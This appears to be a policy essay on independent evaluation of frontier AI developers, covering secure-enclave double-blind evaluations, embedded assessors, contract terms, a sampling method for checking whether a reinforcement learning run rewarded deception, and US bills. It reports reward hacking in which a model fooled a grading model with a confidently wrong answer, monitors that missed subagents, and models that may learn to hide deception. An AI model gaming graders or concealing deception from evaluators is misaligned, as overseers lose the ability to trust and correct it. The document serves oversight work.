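Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time. People spent the other 96% writing and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call.

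Google DeepMind went much further in August 2026, when it announced tests of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, used prompts from MLCommons, a group that builds AI benchmarks. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, neither examiner could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated both the 2024 and the 2026 tests.

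Encryption of this kind slows the chips by less than 5%. The work again mainly took people's time, here for legal agreements and code review. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores for Gemini, so it is evidence that the procedure works but not evidence about how safe the model is.

The pilot also required more trust in Google than the full design would. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and too hard to replace. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. The usual guarantee depends on the cloud provider having little reason to act against the examiner, but here the provider was the company under examination. The pilot was still a large improvement on an API for an examiner worried about prompts leaking into training data by accident, but only a small one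 for an examiner who suspected Google of cheating.

Model size is another obstacle. The pilot needed only one chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model, according to the paper on the 2024 trial. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

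### Seven questions for assessors on site

Assessors have to work inside the company to examine evidence that can't be loaded into an enclave. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions to settle before such an embedded assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what they can do, model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
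| How to gather evidence? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the access of staff who do similar work |
| How long? | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| When? | At the developer's discretion, at set intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
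| What to publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | No set procedure, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board |

A developer may change its models, monitors and permissions soon after a visitor leaves, which is an argument for continuous inspection. Other industries already accept permanent inspectors. American regulators keep at least two at each nuclear power plant, and others work continuously inside the largest banks. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with their hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside periodically review their findings. Rotating the inspectors could also help, but each rotation lets more people learn the secrets.

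The evaluators should get any additional information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. This reverses the EU panel's procedure, in which the expert has to show why a document is necessary. The difference matters most for records that an outsider would not know to ask for.

Quarterly reports would match the schedule on which large developers already send California summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Reporting this often makes sense because a developer could replace several models between yearly reports. The developer would publish a reply stating which recommendations it will adopt and by when.

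Getting a concern resolved has so far depended on the company's goodwill. When METR found that Anthropic's monitors missed subagents, which are agents that other agents start, the company fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. METR's report describes no procedure to follow if it had not. Charnock and colleagues would make a named senior employee formally accountable and escalate serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. As a last resort, they would eventually add a government body, which would receive a largely unredacted report, but they admit that this will be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. They do not specify which findings are serious enough to trigger each step.

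### Terms of the contract

A one-way NDA binds only the evaluator, so nothing in it stops the developer from passing on the evaluator's tests or training on them. A mutual NDA, like the one METR signed for its pilot review of Anthropic, binds both parties. It is the better choice for an evaluator with secret tests. However, its only remedy for an accidental leak is a lawsuit, whereas an enclave might prevent the leak. Either kind of NDA should state that the evaluator's conclusions are not the developer's confidential information. Otherwise the developer could use the agreement to block the report.

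Bans on later employment can serve two different purposes, preventing favoritism and protecting secrets. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they accept pay from a bank they supervised, so that they aren't tempted to go easy on a future employer. The rule doesn't stop them from taking the bank's secrets to a rival, where those secrets would be more valuable. To serve both purposes, a ban might need to keep an AI evaluator from working for either the developer or its competitors, which would rule out many of the best jobs in the field for a year. A developer based in California might struggle to enforce such a ban, because state law generally voids contracts that stop people from taking a job.

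Escorts are standard for visitors to the protected areas of American nuclear plants, and they make sense near servers that store model weights. In an interview, an escort would mostly protect the company by discouraging its staff from speaking honestly. Giving evaluators company laptops and logging their activity can prevent much of the copying without anyone listening in, though the company may also learn from the logs what the evaluators suspect.

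Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. Without a deadline, a company could delay a report until people had lost interest in the model it covers. A contract could also make redactions expire, because a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years.

Even with a deadline, developers and evaluators can disagree about whether a redaction is justified. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei proposed in September that a developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost anything about training. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to resolve disputes over access, and the same people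 could rule on redactions. Developers might object to another person seeing the secret, though a mediator needs only the disputed passage and the reason for cutting it, which is much less than the evaluator has already seen. A mediator could probably have helped most with METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which lost most of its key evidence.

The contract can also preserve the evaluator's right to warn a regulator. The federal immunity for reporting suspected crimes does not cover dangers that aren't illegal, so Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators report serious safety risks too and protecting them from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. A developer may fear that the regulator will leak the information, but in the United States the Trade Secrets Act is probably a stronger deterrent for federal officials than an NDA is for an evaluator.

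### Checking that a training run did not reward deception

Suppose a developer claims that a reinforcement learning run did not reward deception, and an embedded adviser wants to check. The run used 10,000 tasks, each with its own scoring rule, and the full collection is among the company's most valuable secrets.

| Evidence | What the adviser looks for | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| List of all tasks, computing records | Missing tasks | Names and totals only |
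| 300 random tasks with scoring rules | Rewards for deceiving the user or the grader | Clean room, no copies |
| Transcripts of high-scoring attempts | Deception that the grader missed | Clean room, random sample |
| Reward settings | Rewards that depend on the chain of thought | One adviser, with a ban on working for rivals |
| Checkpoints | A rise or sudden fall in deception | Enclave, or an API on the developer's servers |

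The developer first hands over the list of tasks, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each one so that the developer can't swap a task after the adviser has chosen it. Records of computing use help to show whether the list is complete. If the listed tasks account for only 80% of the computation in the run, the adviser should ask about the rest.

The adviser then picks 300 tasks at random and reads them. Each task has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample. If 100 of the 10,000 tasks rewarded deception, the chance of missing them all would be

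0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

so the adviser would almost certainly find at least one. If only ten did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.97^10, or about 74%. By reading 3% of the collection, the adviser can rule out a widespread problem but not a rare one.

An AI model on the developer's servers could scan all 10,000 tasks for rare ones that reward deception, and the adviser would read only those it flagged. The scanner also needs testing, so the adviser could secretly add 50 tasks that reward deception to a copy of the collection and count how many it flags. Anthropic ran a similar check of its own reinforcement learning monitors, which reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. In one hack they missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. This is very close to what the adviser is looking for, and the task itself could have looked innocent,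 so the adviser also needs transcripts of attempts that scored well.

The adviser would run the same deception tests on checkpoints from different stages of training to see whether the model changed, and would look closely at the tasks used just before any rise in deception. With permission to fine-tune, the adviser could also train a checkpoint on invented documents that describe what the grader rewards, then see whether it starts to behave that way. A fall in measured deception is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to hide it. That explanation is more likely if the reward settings favored innocent-looking reasoning. Enclaves have so far held only models small enough for one chip, so for now these tests would probably run on the developer's machines, with an NDA to protect the questions.

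The public report could then state that the adviser read 300 random tasks and found none that rewarded deception, that the scanner caught 45 of 50 planted examples, and that two of the 60 real tasks the scanner flagged did reward deception. The developer's claim would be false as worded, but readers could see that the problem was probably small, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model.

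### Developers' objections

A check like this takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of the work resembles taking on a new employee, that standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce it, and that developers can reuse some of the evidence in reports the law already requires. Even at several million dollars a year, cost is a weak objection for companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The shortage of evaluators is more serious, because those who spend months inside one company can't test another's models.

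Developers may also worry about tests on live systems. An evaluator who attacks a monitor could set off false alarms or interrupt real work. The developer can label the evaluator's traffic so that staff ignore the alarms, but then the evaluator can't learn how staff would respond to a real alarm.

The best objection remains that companies that volunteer access take on legal risks that a rival can avoid by refusing. Contract terms can reduce those risks but can't remove the rival's advantage, whereas a legal requirement to give access could.

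### Access in the American proposals

The Illinois law SB 315 already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the act.

Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee outside verifiers, and would have 180 days to write the rules. A government licence would stop a company from hiring a friendly firm with no relevant skills. The under secretary would also receive reports of incidents, including thefts of model weights and cases where a model deceived its developer to get around controls.

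Members of the public can submit these reports confidentially, so an outside evaluator could use the channel. But the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill contained no protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator who had signed an NDA would therefore have little assurance that the developer couldn't sue them for sending a warning. The July version would also have overridden state laws on outside audits, including the one in Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the three main proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

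The other two proposals would give the government more leverage. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that withheld test results could miss its release date, much as a drug company would, though this threat is weaker for a model the company only uses internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, an approach better suited to internal models. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

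Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. His September terms for Anthropic were more concrete and included desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the clearest proposal on publication. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports.

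If government evaluators were federal employees, the Trade Secrets Act would bind them, which should reassure developers. But the act would also make it risky for them to publish their findings unless Congress gave them a legal right to do so.
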